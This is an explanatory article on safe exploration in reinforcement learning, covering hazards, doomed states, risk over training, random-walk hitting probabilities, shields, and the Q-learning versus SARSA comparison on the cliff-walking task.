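# Random exploration, reachable hazards and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

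## States, actions, hazards and exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and observing the results. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to control robots, play games, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. Trying actions is risky when the agent controls a machine that can break, because it may wreck the machine with an action whose effects it has not yet learned. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the experience it needs without causing such damage, and of how large the danger is if nobody takes precautions.

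Most of this work uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for rewards, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Each transition probability is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. As the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes, this is a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A car's position alone is not enough, for instance, because where the car will be in a second also depends on its speed.

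The same chapter describes a small MDP in which a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, either high or low. On a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. On a low battery it can also return to its base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but uses power. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and runs it flat with probability 1 − β. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, which gives a reward of −3, compared with 1 for each can collected.

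Now suppose nobody comes. The model gains a third state, *flat*, where every action leads back to *flat*. A state that the process can never leave is called absorbing. *Flat* is also hazardous, meaning that the designers want the robot never to enter it. In research on simulated robots, the hazard is often a fall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) counted a violation whenever a simulated humanoid fell over or the head of a running "cheetah" touched the ground. The mathematics of an MDP does not mark states as hazardous, so people have to list the hazards and may leave some out.

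A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is choosing actions at random. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards that occurs. Many tasks break up into episodes, such as games or attempts at a maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and the environment then resets to a starting state regardless of what happened in that episode. Resetting a simulator costs nothing, but resetting a real machine costs money and may be impossible.

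### Why a learner has to explore

If the can-collecting robot knew α, β and the rewards, it could compute the best policy and would have no reason to experiment. A learner starts without these numbers, and from a reward it can learn only how good the chosen action was, not whether another would have been better. If its first search finds nothing and its first wait happens to bring a can, a learner that always repeats the action that has looked best so far may wait forever. So learning algorithms deliberately take some actions that do not look best.

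The crudest way to explore is to choose uniformly at random among the available actions. Epsilon-greedy exploration does this with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the highest-valued action 92.5% of the time, because the random draw can also land on it, and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration makes an action's probability rise smoothly with its estimated value, so the agent still sometimes takes actions with very low estimates, but less often than middling ones.

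A robot's joint is controlled by a continuous quantity such as a torque, rather than by a choice among a few discrete actions. A common way to explore is to add noise, in the form of a small random number, to the torque the policy proposes. Alternatively, the policy can sample each torque from a distribution, with training that favours keeping the distribution wide. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses this second method, after collecting a first batch of data with a purely random policy.

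Bonuses for rarely visited states produce exploration without randomness, because the agent plans as if unfamiliar transitions gave extra reward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes the R-MAX algorithm, in which this bonus equals the largest reward available anywhere in the MDP and applies to every transition the agent does not yet know well enough. The agent therefore seeks out unfamiliar states, and a hazard it has never visited gets the same bonus as any other unfamiliar state.

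In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues judged random, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration unsafe because their random component leaves some chance of a damaging action. Removing the randomness does not remove the danger, because an agent that is unsure how its surroundings respond is unsure what any action will do. Every interaction is therefore to some degree an experiment, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of robots that learn while in use.

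### What the agent can reach and what it probably will

The set of states reachable within n steps begins with a starting state. Each step adds every state that some action can lead to from a state already in the set, with any probability above zero, however small. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines the one-step version this way for an environment in which each action has one certain outcome. If the MDP is drawn as a graph with an arrow for each possible transition, the reachable set contains the starting state and every state that can be reached from it by following at most n arrows. From a high battery, the robot can be at *low* after one step and at *flat* after two.

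The hitting probability of *flat* is the chance that a trajectory enters that state at least once within a stated number of steps, and it depends on the policy. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" never takes the arrow from *low* to *flat*, so its hitting probability is zero even though *flat* is in the reachable set. A policy that picks actions at random can take that arrow.

Exploration blurs this distinction. If the careful policy becomes epsilon-greedy, it will sometimes choose "search" at random on a low battery, so the transition it avoided can happen again. A policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can reach any state the graph allows. The chance of reaching a particular state on a given step may be one in ten or one in a billion, and these chances accumulate over many steps.

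### Hazardous states and doomed states

An agent can be unsafe even in a state that is not listed as hazardous. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is close to a pedestrian and moving fast. It has not hit anyone, but it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once, whereas a car further back at a sensible speed could still stop. The first car is in a doomed state, which is harmless in itself but from which the agent can no longer avoid the hazard.

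Doomed states are hard to deal with because they may not look bad. Hans and colleagues built a toy model of a gas turbine with this difficulty. The agent raises, lowers or holds the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. More fuel produces more power, but the combustion chamber hums. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, with a minimum of one fifth of the fuel level, so it keeps growing while the fuel level is above 0.5. Reward rises with fuel and falls with heavy humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage.

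In the turbine equations, suppose the fuel starts at 0.5 and the humming at its floor of 0.1, and the agent chooses "increase" every time. After seven increases, the fuel is at 0.85, the humming is at 0.98, and the latest reward is 2.86. The agent can still avoid damage if it now cuts the fuel at every step, in which case the humming climbs to about 5.7 and then fades. An eighth increase raises the reward to 3.14 but makes damage unavoidable. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming passes 10 on the fourth step and the reward drops to about −2. Holding or raising the fuel only makes the humming grow faster. A learner watching its rewards would have seen them rise at every step through the eighth increase.

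The engineer who lists the hazards usually cannot list the doomed states, because that requires knowing how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer only for the hazards, and assume that a violation follows from any doomed state within some fixed number of steps. For the car, the stopping time sets that number. The assumption seems reasonable for braking and falling over, but much less so for slow damage, such as a leak that takes months to empty a tank.

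Papers use different terms for doomed states, and the terms don't all mean the same thing. Thomas and colleagues call these states "irrecoverable", as does *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which calls a state "viable" if at least one policy starting there never enters an unsafe state. Hans and colleagues use "supercritical" for any state from which no policy can *guarantee* that damage never occurs. These definitions agree when every action has one certain outcome, but differ when outcomes are uncertain. A state from which the best policy still has a one-in-a-million chance of damage is supercritical, though hardly doomed in the way the car is. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that an unlucky sequence typically has some tiny chance of breaking the system, so requiring certainty would rule out nearly everything on most real machines. The practical alternative is to require that the policy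 avoid damage with a stated probability.

### Risk per step, per episode and over the whole of training

A risk or risk limit of one in a thousand means different things depending on whether it applies to a step, an episode or the whole of training. Per-step risk is the chance of entering a hazardous state on a single step. Per-episode risk is the chance of doing so at least once before the episode ends, and whole-training risk is the chance of doing so at least once across all training episodes.

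Papers on safe reinforcement learning measure safety in different ways. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the common safety constraints into seven forms. Some apply at every step. Another limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, and one of the most popular limits the expected total of a safety cost over the episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the expected total number of collisions differs from the probability of a collision. Similarly, if each step in a forbidden zone has a cost of 1, a drone that spends fifty steps there during one flight adds fifty to the total cost but only one to the number of unsafe flights. The two measures are equal when a trajectory can incur this cost at most once, and *Safe Reinforcement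 Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses such an equivalence to turn a limit on probability into a limit on cost.

Whole-training risk is the easiest of the three to overlook. Mestres and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy keeps to its safety constraint, up to an error margin. If the constraint is that at most 1% of episodes end in a collision, each policy may collide at that rate, and the algorithm runs a whole batch of episodes with each policy to improve it. The theorem therefore limits per-episode risk at every stage of learning but puts no such limit on the chance of at least one collision during the entire run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* comes closer to limiting whole-training risk, since its training budget can be a maximum number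 of unsafe trajectories. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) similarly distinguishes its own guarantee about the *total* chance of catastrophe from guarantees that the *average* chance goes to zero, since an average can shrink towards zero while the total keeps growing.

Safety during learning is also different from safety of the finished policy. A simulated humanoid might fall ten thousand times while learning a policy that never falls. That is a success if only the finished policy matters, but on hardware the early falls might well have ended the project. Thomas and colleagues point out that algorithms that learn without a model of their surroundings typically have to commit some safety violations before they can learn to avoid them. One answer is to train in simulation, as Mestres and colleagues did before moving the finished policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid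 and a Crazyflie drone. For cases where learning has to happen in the real world, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a good policy is no use if the agent did irreparable damage while learning it. Training without violations does not guarantee a safe policy either, because the policy may meet situations that never occurred in training.

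### Ergodicity

Theorists have proved that many exploring algorithms learn well, but most of the proofs assume that no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The can-collecting robot's MDP is ergodic as long as somebody rescues the robot. Without the rescue, no policy leads out of *flat*, which is then a trap, meaning a set of states (here just one) from which the agent can no longer reach the rest. A trap need not be hazardous. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers who avoid a slope into a valley that has no lift back up.

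Learning theorists usually call this property "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for something stricter. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, describes an MDP as ergodic if the agent keeps returning to every state under *every* policy. The robot's MDP is not ergodic in this sense, with or without a rescuer, because the battery level never changes if the robot always waits. Boone also states that an MDP with finitely many states and actions is communicating exactly when every policy that gives each action some chance keeps returning to every state. In a communicating MDP, such a policy will visit every bad state and will always get out again.

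Without this assumption, or some substitute for it, no guarantee is possible. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Any rule the agent follows goes wrong in some version of the problem, and the agent cannot try again.

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved a guarantee that depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another. They measured a learner by its regret, the reward an optimal policy would have collected over T steps minus the reward the learner collected. Their algorithm's regret grows no faster than D·S·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions in each. D, the diameter, is the average number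 of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair where this takes longest. When D is finite, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows, despite early mistakes, because √T grows more slowly than T. If recovering from some mistake takes a thousand steps on average even under the best policy, D is at least a thousand, and if recovery is impossible, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) is unusually explicit about this, listing among its assumptions that the agent can always recover from a wrong action.

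Some guarantees avoid the ergodicity assumption by measuring only how well the agent does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is as good as any other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors tend to present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, even though a crashed robot helicopter cannot recover on its own.

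## How a random walker's chance of entering a hazard grows with each step

An agent cannot leave an absorbing hazard once it enters, so its hitting probability can rise over time but never fall. A random walk on a row of five squares, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right, shows how fast it can rise. Square 0 is an absorbing hazard, the other squares are safe, and there is a wall to the right of square 4. The walker starts on square 4, the farthest from the hazard. At each step it moves left or right with probability 1/2 each, except that a step into the wall leaves it on square 4.

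In MDP terms, the walker has two actions and a fixed policy of choosing between them by coin toss. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. A Markov chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and can reach one from every other state, perhaps in several steps. The LibreTexts textbook page *Absorbing Markov Chains* introduces these chains with a very similar walk, in which a man wanders at random between his home and a bar and stays at whichever he reaches first.

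### Counting the walks that stay safe

The calculation starts from a table of the moves between safe squares, called the matrix Q in the textbook. Each row represents the walker's current square and each column represents its next one.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Three of the rows add up to 1. The row for square 1 adds up to only 1/2, because the other half of the probability leads into the hazard.

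The entry in row i and column j of Qⁿ is the probability that a walker starting on square i is on square j after n steps. A walker on square j has been safe the whole time, since no walker leaves square 0 after entering it. The sum of row i is therefore the survival probability, and the hitting probability by step n is 1 minus that sum.

Repeated averaging is a quicker way to do this by hand. To survive n + 1 steps, the walker must take one step and then survive n more from where it lands. So its chance of surviving n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step chances at the two squares where it might land, counting the hazard as 0. If every safe square starts at 100%, four rounds of averaging give survival probabilities of 37.5%, 62.5%, 87.5% and 93.75% for squares 1 to 4.

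| Steps | Hitting probability from square 4 | Hitting probability from square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

A walker that starts on square 4 cannot enter the hazard in its first three steps, because the hazard is four steps away. It can enter on the fourth step only by moving left four times in a row, which has probability 1/16, or 6.25%. The absence of accidents in the first three steps is therefore no evidence of how safe the next fifty will be.

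The hitting probability tends to 100%, as LibreTexts proves for every absorbing chain with finitely many states. From any safe square, the walker has at least a 1/16 chance of reaching the hazard within the next four steps. Its chance of surviving four steps is therefore at most 15/16 wherever it starts, and its chance of surviving k such blocks is at most (15/16)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The bound is crude, since it allows a 72% chance of survival after 20 steps when the true figure is 36%. As long as the hazard is reachable from every square and the transition probabilities stay the same, the walker will eventually enter it, however small those probabilities are.

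### How long the walker lasts on average

Let t(i) be the average number of steps before a walker on square i enters the hazard. The walker takes one step and then has the average remaining time of wherever it lands, so

t(i) = 1 + ½·t(i − 1) + ½·t(i + 1),

with t(0) = 0. At the wall, t(5) simply stands for t(4), because a step to the right leaves the walker where it was.

Rearranging the equation shows that the gain in average time from starting one square further away shrinks by 2 steps with each square. The wall makes the gain from square 4 to an imaginary square 5 zero, so the gain is 2 steps from square 3 to 4, 4 steps from 2 to 3, 6 steps from 1 to 2, and 8 steps from 0 to 1. Adding these up from square 0 gives average times of 8, 14, 18 and 20 steps for squares 1 to 4, or i(9 − i) steps for square i.

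The textbook calculates averages like these from the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Its entries are the average numbers of visits to each square before absorption. A walker starting on square 4 spends an average of 8 steps there (counting the start), 6 on square 3, 4 on square 2 and 2 on square 1, again a total of 20.

More than half of all walkers enter the hazard by step 15, even though they take 20 steps on average, because a few last far longer and raise the average.

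### The survival eigenvalue

After the first few steps, the survival probability shrinks by almost the same factor at every step. To find that factor, look for numbers h(1) to h(4), one for each square, that keep their proportions when averaged as above and only shrink by a common factor λ:

½·h(i − 1) + ½·h(i + 1) = λ·h(i).

The function h must satisfy h(0) = 0 at the hazard and h(5) = h(4) at the wall. h(i) = sin(iθ) solves the equation with λ = cos θ, because sin((i − 1)θ) + sin((i + 1)θ) = 2·cos θ·sin(iθ). It is zero at i = 0, and it meets the wall condition if sin 5θ = sin 4θ. The smallest positive solution is θ = 20°, where sin 100° = sin 80°.

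The factor is therefore cos 20°, or 0.940. This is the survival eigenvalue, the largest eigenvalue of Q. The other angles that fit are 60°, 100° and 140°, and their factors are 0.5, −0.17 and −0.77. All of these are smaller in size, so their effects fade and leave

survival probability from square 4 ≈ 1.24 × 0.940ⁿ.

At n = 10 this gives 66.6%, compared with an exact value of 66.4%. The starting square affects only the coefficient, which is 1.24 for square 4 and 0.43 for square 1, next to the hazard. In the long run, the walker's chance of still being alive falls by 6% of its current value with each step from either start, but it is about 2.9 times as high for a walker that started on square 4.

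The curve thus starts with a delay that depends on the distance to the hazard, fluctuates for a few steps, and then decays geometrically. For a walker that started on square 4 and is still safe, the chance of entering the hazard is 6.3% on step 4, 3.3% on step 5, 6.9% on step 6 and 4.6% on step 7, before it settles near 6.0%. The chance fluctuates because an ordinary step takes the walker from an even square to an odd one or the reverse, so the walker can enter square 0 on an odd-numbered step only if it has bumped into the wall along the way.

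Adding safe squares greatly delays the walker's entry into the hazard but does not prevent it. With m safe squares instead of four, the same derivation gives an average of m(m + 1) steps from the far end and a survival eigenvalue of cos(180°/(2m + 1)). For 40 squares, the first 39 steps carry no risk and the average is 1,640 steps, about eighty times the average for four squares, though the distance is only ten times as long. The eigenvalue is 0.99925, which is still below 1, so the hitting probability still tends to 100%.

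### Where the survivors are

The decay becomes steady because the proportion of surviving walkers on each square settles to a fixed value. Among walkers that have avoided the hazard for a long time, about 12.1% are on square 1, 22.7% on square 2, 30.5% on square 3 and 34.7% on square 4. Half of those on square 1 enter the hazard on the next step, which is 6.0% of all survivors. The rest are spread over the squares in the same proportions as before.

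Such a pattern is called a quasi-stationary distribution. Méléard and Villemonais (2011) survey its uses in ecology in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*. They define it as a starting distribution that stays the same over time among the cases not yet absorbed. Their main example is an animal population that will certainly die out but may first fluctuate around a stable size for a very long time.

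If the walker starts from the quasi-stationary distribution μ, its probability of survival decays geometrically from the first step. In Méléard and Villemonais's proof, a walker that has survived t steps is distributed exactly as it was at the start, so its chance of surviving s more steps is the same as its chance of surviving the first s. The probability of surviving t + s steps is therefore the product of the probabilities of surviving t steps and s steps. Since the survival probability starts at 1 and tends to zero, in discrete time it must equal λⁿ after n steps, where λ is the probability of surviving one step from μ. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) gives the same result in matrix form as μQ = λμ.

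Most walkers do not start from this distribution, but they approach it. The version of the theorem in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) covers finite chains in which every safe state can reach every other without passing through the hazard. Such a chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and the survivors converge to it from any starting state. (Strictly, convergence also requires that the chain not alternate forever between two groups of states, and steps into the wall rule that out here.)

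Méléard and Villemonais connect this to a puzzle about ageing. Demographers long believed that the human death rate keeps growing exponentially with age, but later observations showed that the growth slows or even stops among the very old. A process with a quasi-stationary distribution has such a plateau. Only the risk per step for those still alive levels off, while the total share of deaths keeps rising towards 100%. A machine's constant failure rate can likewise be mistaken for a stable level of safety, even though the chance that it has already failed keeps rising.

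The survey also considers whether the survivors' chance of an accident on the next step settles before most of the accidents have happened. For the walker it does, coming within about 10% of its final value by step 10, when two thirds of walkers are still safe. In other systems settling takes far longer than a typical lifetime, so the survival eigenvalue describes only the very few cases that last that long.

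### Multiplying independent risks

A simpler formula is common in discussions of repeated risk. If each step has a probability p of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a random walker has a one in a thousand chance of entering a hazard at each step, its chance of entering one within a thousand steps is about 63%. For n steps with risk p per step, the total risk is close to n·p while n·p is small, so ten times as many steps means about ten times the risk. Growth slows later because more of the walks have already entered a hazard.

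The formula assumes that, after any run of safe steps, the chance of an accident on the next step is p. But the walker's chance depends on its position: it is 1/2 on square 1 and zero everywhere else. With p set to the walker's long-run rate of 6.0%, the formula gives a 17% chance of an accident within three steps, when the true chance is zero. It gives 71% within 20 steps, compared with a true 64%, and 96% within 50 steps, compared with a true 94%. The formula is exact only for a walker that starts from the quasi-stationary distribution.

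Dependence can cause much larger errors than this. Suppose one robot in a hundred has brakes that never work, and the rest have brakes that never fail. The chance that a randomly chosen robot's brakes fail on a given stop is 1%. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a hundred stops, but the true chance is still 1%, because the same faulty robots fail every time. Without any assumption about dependence, one can say only that the total risk is at most the sum of the risks of the individual steps.

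A more general version of the formula, which is always correct, multiplies the chances of surviving each step *given* survival so far, and these need not be equal. If the conditional risk on step k is 1/(k + 1), the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. If the risk on step k is 1/(k + 1)², the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half. Both risks shrink towards zero, but an accident is eventually certain only in the first case, because the second risk shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to stay finite.

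### When the risk levels off below certainty

A walker that can also stop at a goal may never enter the hazard. Suppose the wall is replaced by a square 5 where the walker stops for good. Let r(i) be the chance of ever entering the hazard from square i, with r(0) = 1 and r(5) = 0. On each square in between, r(i) is the average of its values on the two neighbouring squares, so it falls in a straight line. The chance from square 4 is therefore 20%. LibreTexts gives the same figure for its five-block version of the walk, along with an average duration of four steps.

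This is the gambler's ruin problem. A gambler with four coins bets one at a time on fair tosses and stops on reaching five coins or none. The chance of going broke is 20%. If the target is 100 coins instead of five, that chance rises to 96%, because the gambler has much more time to go broke.

If Q still covers only squares 1 to 4, its largest eigenvalue is cos 36°, or 0.81, but this now measures how fast walkers leave those squares for either end. A walker at the goal is safe and should count as a survivor, so Q should also cover square 5. Its largest eigenvalue is then 1, and the hitting probability no longer has to reach 100%.

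The risk levels off within an episode, but it can keep growing over the whole of training. If the environment puts the walker back on square 4 each time it reaches the goal, every episode has a 20% chance of ending in the hazard. The episodes are independent, so the simple formula is exact, and the chance of at least one accident in ten episodes is 89%.

If the row of squares continues forever to the right, with no wall and no goal, the walker is still certain to enter the hazard eventually, but it does so much more slowly. Starting from square 4, it has a 31% chance of still being safe after 100 steps, compared with 0.25% when the wall is there, and a 10% chance after 1,000 steps. The chance of survival after n steps falls roughly as 1/√n, which is slower than any geometric rate, and the average time to reach the hazard is infinite. The theorem about a unique quasi-stationary distribution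 no longer applies because it covers only finitely many states.

In three dimensions, a random walker is no longer certain to hit a hazard. Pólya's theorem, which the textbook chapter *Markov chains* derives, concerns a walker on an endless grid that moves to each neighbouring point with equal probability. The walker is certain to return to its starting point in one or two dimensions, but in three or more it may never return. In three dimensions, the chance of ever returning is about 34%, and so is the chance of ever hitting a single hazardous point next to the start, because there is so much room that most walkers drift away for good. These odds don't carry over to real machines, which work in limited spaces and usually have more than one way to break.

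### Forbidding one action

Putting the wall back forbids the walker to step left from square 1. If its coin flip comes up "left" there, it stays where it is. The first row of Q becomes 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, so every row adds up to 1. The survival eigenvalue is then 1, and the hitting probability stays zero however many steps the walker takes. Forbidding this one action on one square is enough, and the walker still moves at random everywhere else. A component that enforces such a ban is called a shield.

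The result depends on the ban holding every time. Suppose that on 1% of the steps taken from square 1, the ban fails and the walker moves into the hazard. While it survives, the walker spends about a quarter of its time on each square, so its risk is about 0.25% per step. The simple formula gives a 22% chance of entering the hazard within 100 steps and 92% within 1,000. The full calculation with Qⁿ gives 21% and 91%, slightly less because the walker starts on the square furthest from the hazard.

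The imperfect ban raises the average time to the hazard from 20 steps to 412. But the survival eigenvalue is 0.9975, and a finite chain can avoid the hazard forever only if that eigenvalue is 1. A designer might accept the imperfect ban if the walker needs to last 50 steps, but not if it needs to last 10,000. A similar calculation applies to an epsilon-greedy learner if its random actions can include the forbidden one.

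### Small sets that trajectories rarely leave

The walker's safe squares were given in advance. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2023) instead starts from a policy and examines which states its trajectories usually stay within. The paper defines the escape probability of a set of states as the chance that a trajectory of a fixed length visits at least one state outside the set. The aim is to find the smallest set whose escape probability is at most a chosen limit.

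The escape probability of a known set is easy to compute when the transition probabilities are known. Cohen and colleagues merge all the states outside the set into one absorbing state and calculate the chance of ending there, as was done for square 0. For three steps of the original walk from square 4, the escape probability is 37.5% for the set {3, 4} and 12.5% for {2, 3, 4}, so three squares are enough if the limit is 15%. The set of all four safe squares has an escape probability of zero.

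Finding the best set in a large system is much harder. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two-step trajectories in a known chain, so no efficient method can solve every case exactly unless P = NP. Their proof uses a random walk on a network where every node has d links. The walker stays within a set of k nodes for two steps with probability ((k − 1)/d)² only if all the nodes in the set are linked to one another, and finding such a set is a known hard problem.

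Picking the most visited states does not work well either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a light version of an office program from the states its users visit most, and leaves out the state for saving the file. Taking every state that appears in a sample of trajectories avoids this, but a single odd trajectory can add hundreds of states that hardly anyone needs.

Their algorithm samples trajectories and favours those that add few states, accepting a trajectory with k new states with probability 1/k. A sampled trajectory therefore adds one state on average, whether it has one new state or a hundred. The algorithm stops once the estimated escape probability is slightly above twice the limit. While the escape probability is above twice the limit, at least half of the escaping trajectories lie entirely inside the best possible set, so on average at least half of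 the added states belong to that set. If the estimates are accurate, the final set has an expected size of at most twice the smallest possible and an escape probability of little more than twice the limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid where an agent crosses from the left side to a goal on the right, and one move in ten drifts downwards. One policy went right until it reached the last column and then went up. More than 80% of its trajectories stayed entirely within 250 of the 900 cells (about 28%). A second policy went to the middle row first and then right. It took longer to reach the goal, but more than 85% of its trajectories stayed within 14% of the cells. The choice of policy can therefore greatly change how much of the environment an engineer would have to check.

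"Safe" has an unusual meaning in this work because the method does not use a list of hazards. The safe set contains what the policy normally does, including crashing if it normally crashes. The method is useful for noticing unusual behaviour or deciding where to inspect first. An escape probability near 20% would be far too high if everything outside the set were dangerous.

### Learning to raise the survival eigenvalue

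Since the survival eigenvalue determines how fast the danger accumulates, a controller could try to make it as large as possible. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) presents a learning algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm splits each decision into a regular action, which pursues the task, and an emergency action, which protects the system. It chooses emergency actions to maximise the logarithm of the survival eigenvalue. This logarithm is −0.062 for the original walker and reaches its maximum, zero, when the walker can stay safe forever.

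The emergency part is designed for the worst case behavior of the regular part, so its protection does not depend on the task policy avoiding risk. The problem is "risk-sensitive" because the probability of surviving a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. If one of those probabilities is zero, the product is zero no matter how safe the other steps are, whereas in an average many safe steps could make up for a fatal one.

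If the transition probabilities were known, one could find the largest eigenvalue of Q by repeatedly multiplying a set of numbers by Q and rescaling the result, because the rescaling factor converges to that eigenvalue. Lin and colleagues' algorithm does something similar using only experience. It keeps a positive score for every combination of state, regular action and emergency action. When a step leads into a hazard, it moves that combination's score towards zero. After a safe step, it moves the score towards the best guaranteed score in the new state, divided by one fixed reference score. Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the scores converge and the reference score converges to the best achievable eigenvalue.

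A second part of the algorithm learns more slowly and picks the regular actions with the lowest average cost. It weights transitions as if the system were going to stay safe indefinitely. In the original walker example, among walks that never enter the hazard, a walker on square 2 steps left only 28% of the time rather than 50%, and a walker on square 1 always steps right. The weighting need not distort anything if perfect safety is achievable. Otherwise, it measures the average cost for trajectories that stay safe, which reflects little of what happens in those that end in an accident.

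Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid, with three hazardous cells forming a barrier between the start on one side and the goal on the other. The agent's regular action is a direction, and its emergency action is a mode, either Normal or Shield. In Normal mode, the agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips to another side or stays put. In Shield mode, it moves as intended 60% of the time, but any move that would enter a hazard leaves it where it is. The shortest safe route takes eight moves.

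They trained each method for 150,000 steps with 100 different random seeds, then tested the learned policies over at most 60 decisions. Their algorithm's policies had exactly zero probability of entering a hazard and reached the goal more often than two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO. Both had a high probability of entering a hazard, even though they had the same two modes available.

Shield mode makes an accident impossible by construction, so the algorithm only had to learn to select it. This is easier than learning to get past the barrier safely with ordinary moves. The comparison still shows that methods with access to perfect protection can fail to use it.

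The zero also applies only to the finished policies, which Lin and colleagues tested with exploration switched off. During training, the agent explored with probability 0.1, and the environment returned it to a safe cell after each accident. They state that their safety guarantee doesn't cover exploratory training or a policy obtained after limited exploratory training. Their convergence proof requires the agent to try every combination of actions in every safe state infinitely often, including Normal mode beside a hazard.

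## What occasional random actions cost a learner on the cliff grid

An agent that takes one action in ten at random can lose a lot of reward even after it has learned the best route. The standard example is the Cliff Walking task in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid 4 squares high and 12 squares wide. It starts in the bottom left corner, its goal is the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that a step onto the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

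The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 steps. The route along the top row takes 17.

### How Q-learning and SARSA value the edge

The textbook compares two algorithms on this task. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After an action with reward r has led from s to s′, Q-learning updates the estimate as follows:

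Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum covers all actions available in s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards (in this task γ = 1, so they count in full). SARSA replaces the maximum with the estimate for a′, the action the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

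Its name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

The two updates differ when the next action is not the one with the highest estimate. If the agent steps right onto an edge square and then randomly steps down, Q-learning's update for the step right still uses the value of continuing safely, while SARSA's uses the value of the fall, which loses 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. A random step down occurs on 2.5% of visits and loses roughly 110 points more than carrying on, so each edge square lowers SARSA's average estimate for the route by nearly 3 points. Ten edge squares lower it by more than 25 points, while the detour along the top row takes only 4 extra steps.

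Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, which is best for an agent that never acts at random. SARSA learns a path farther from the edge, which suits an agent that keeps exploring. SARSA is called "on-policy" because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Q-learning is called "off-policy" because it evaluates a different policy.

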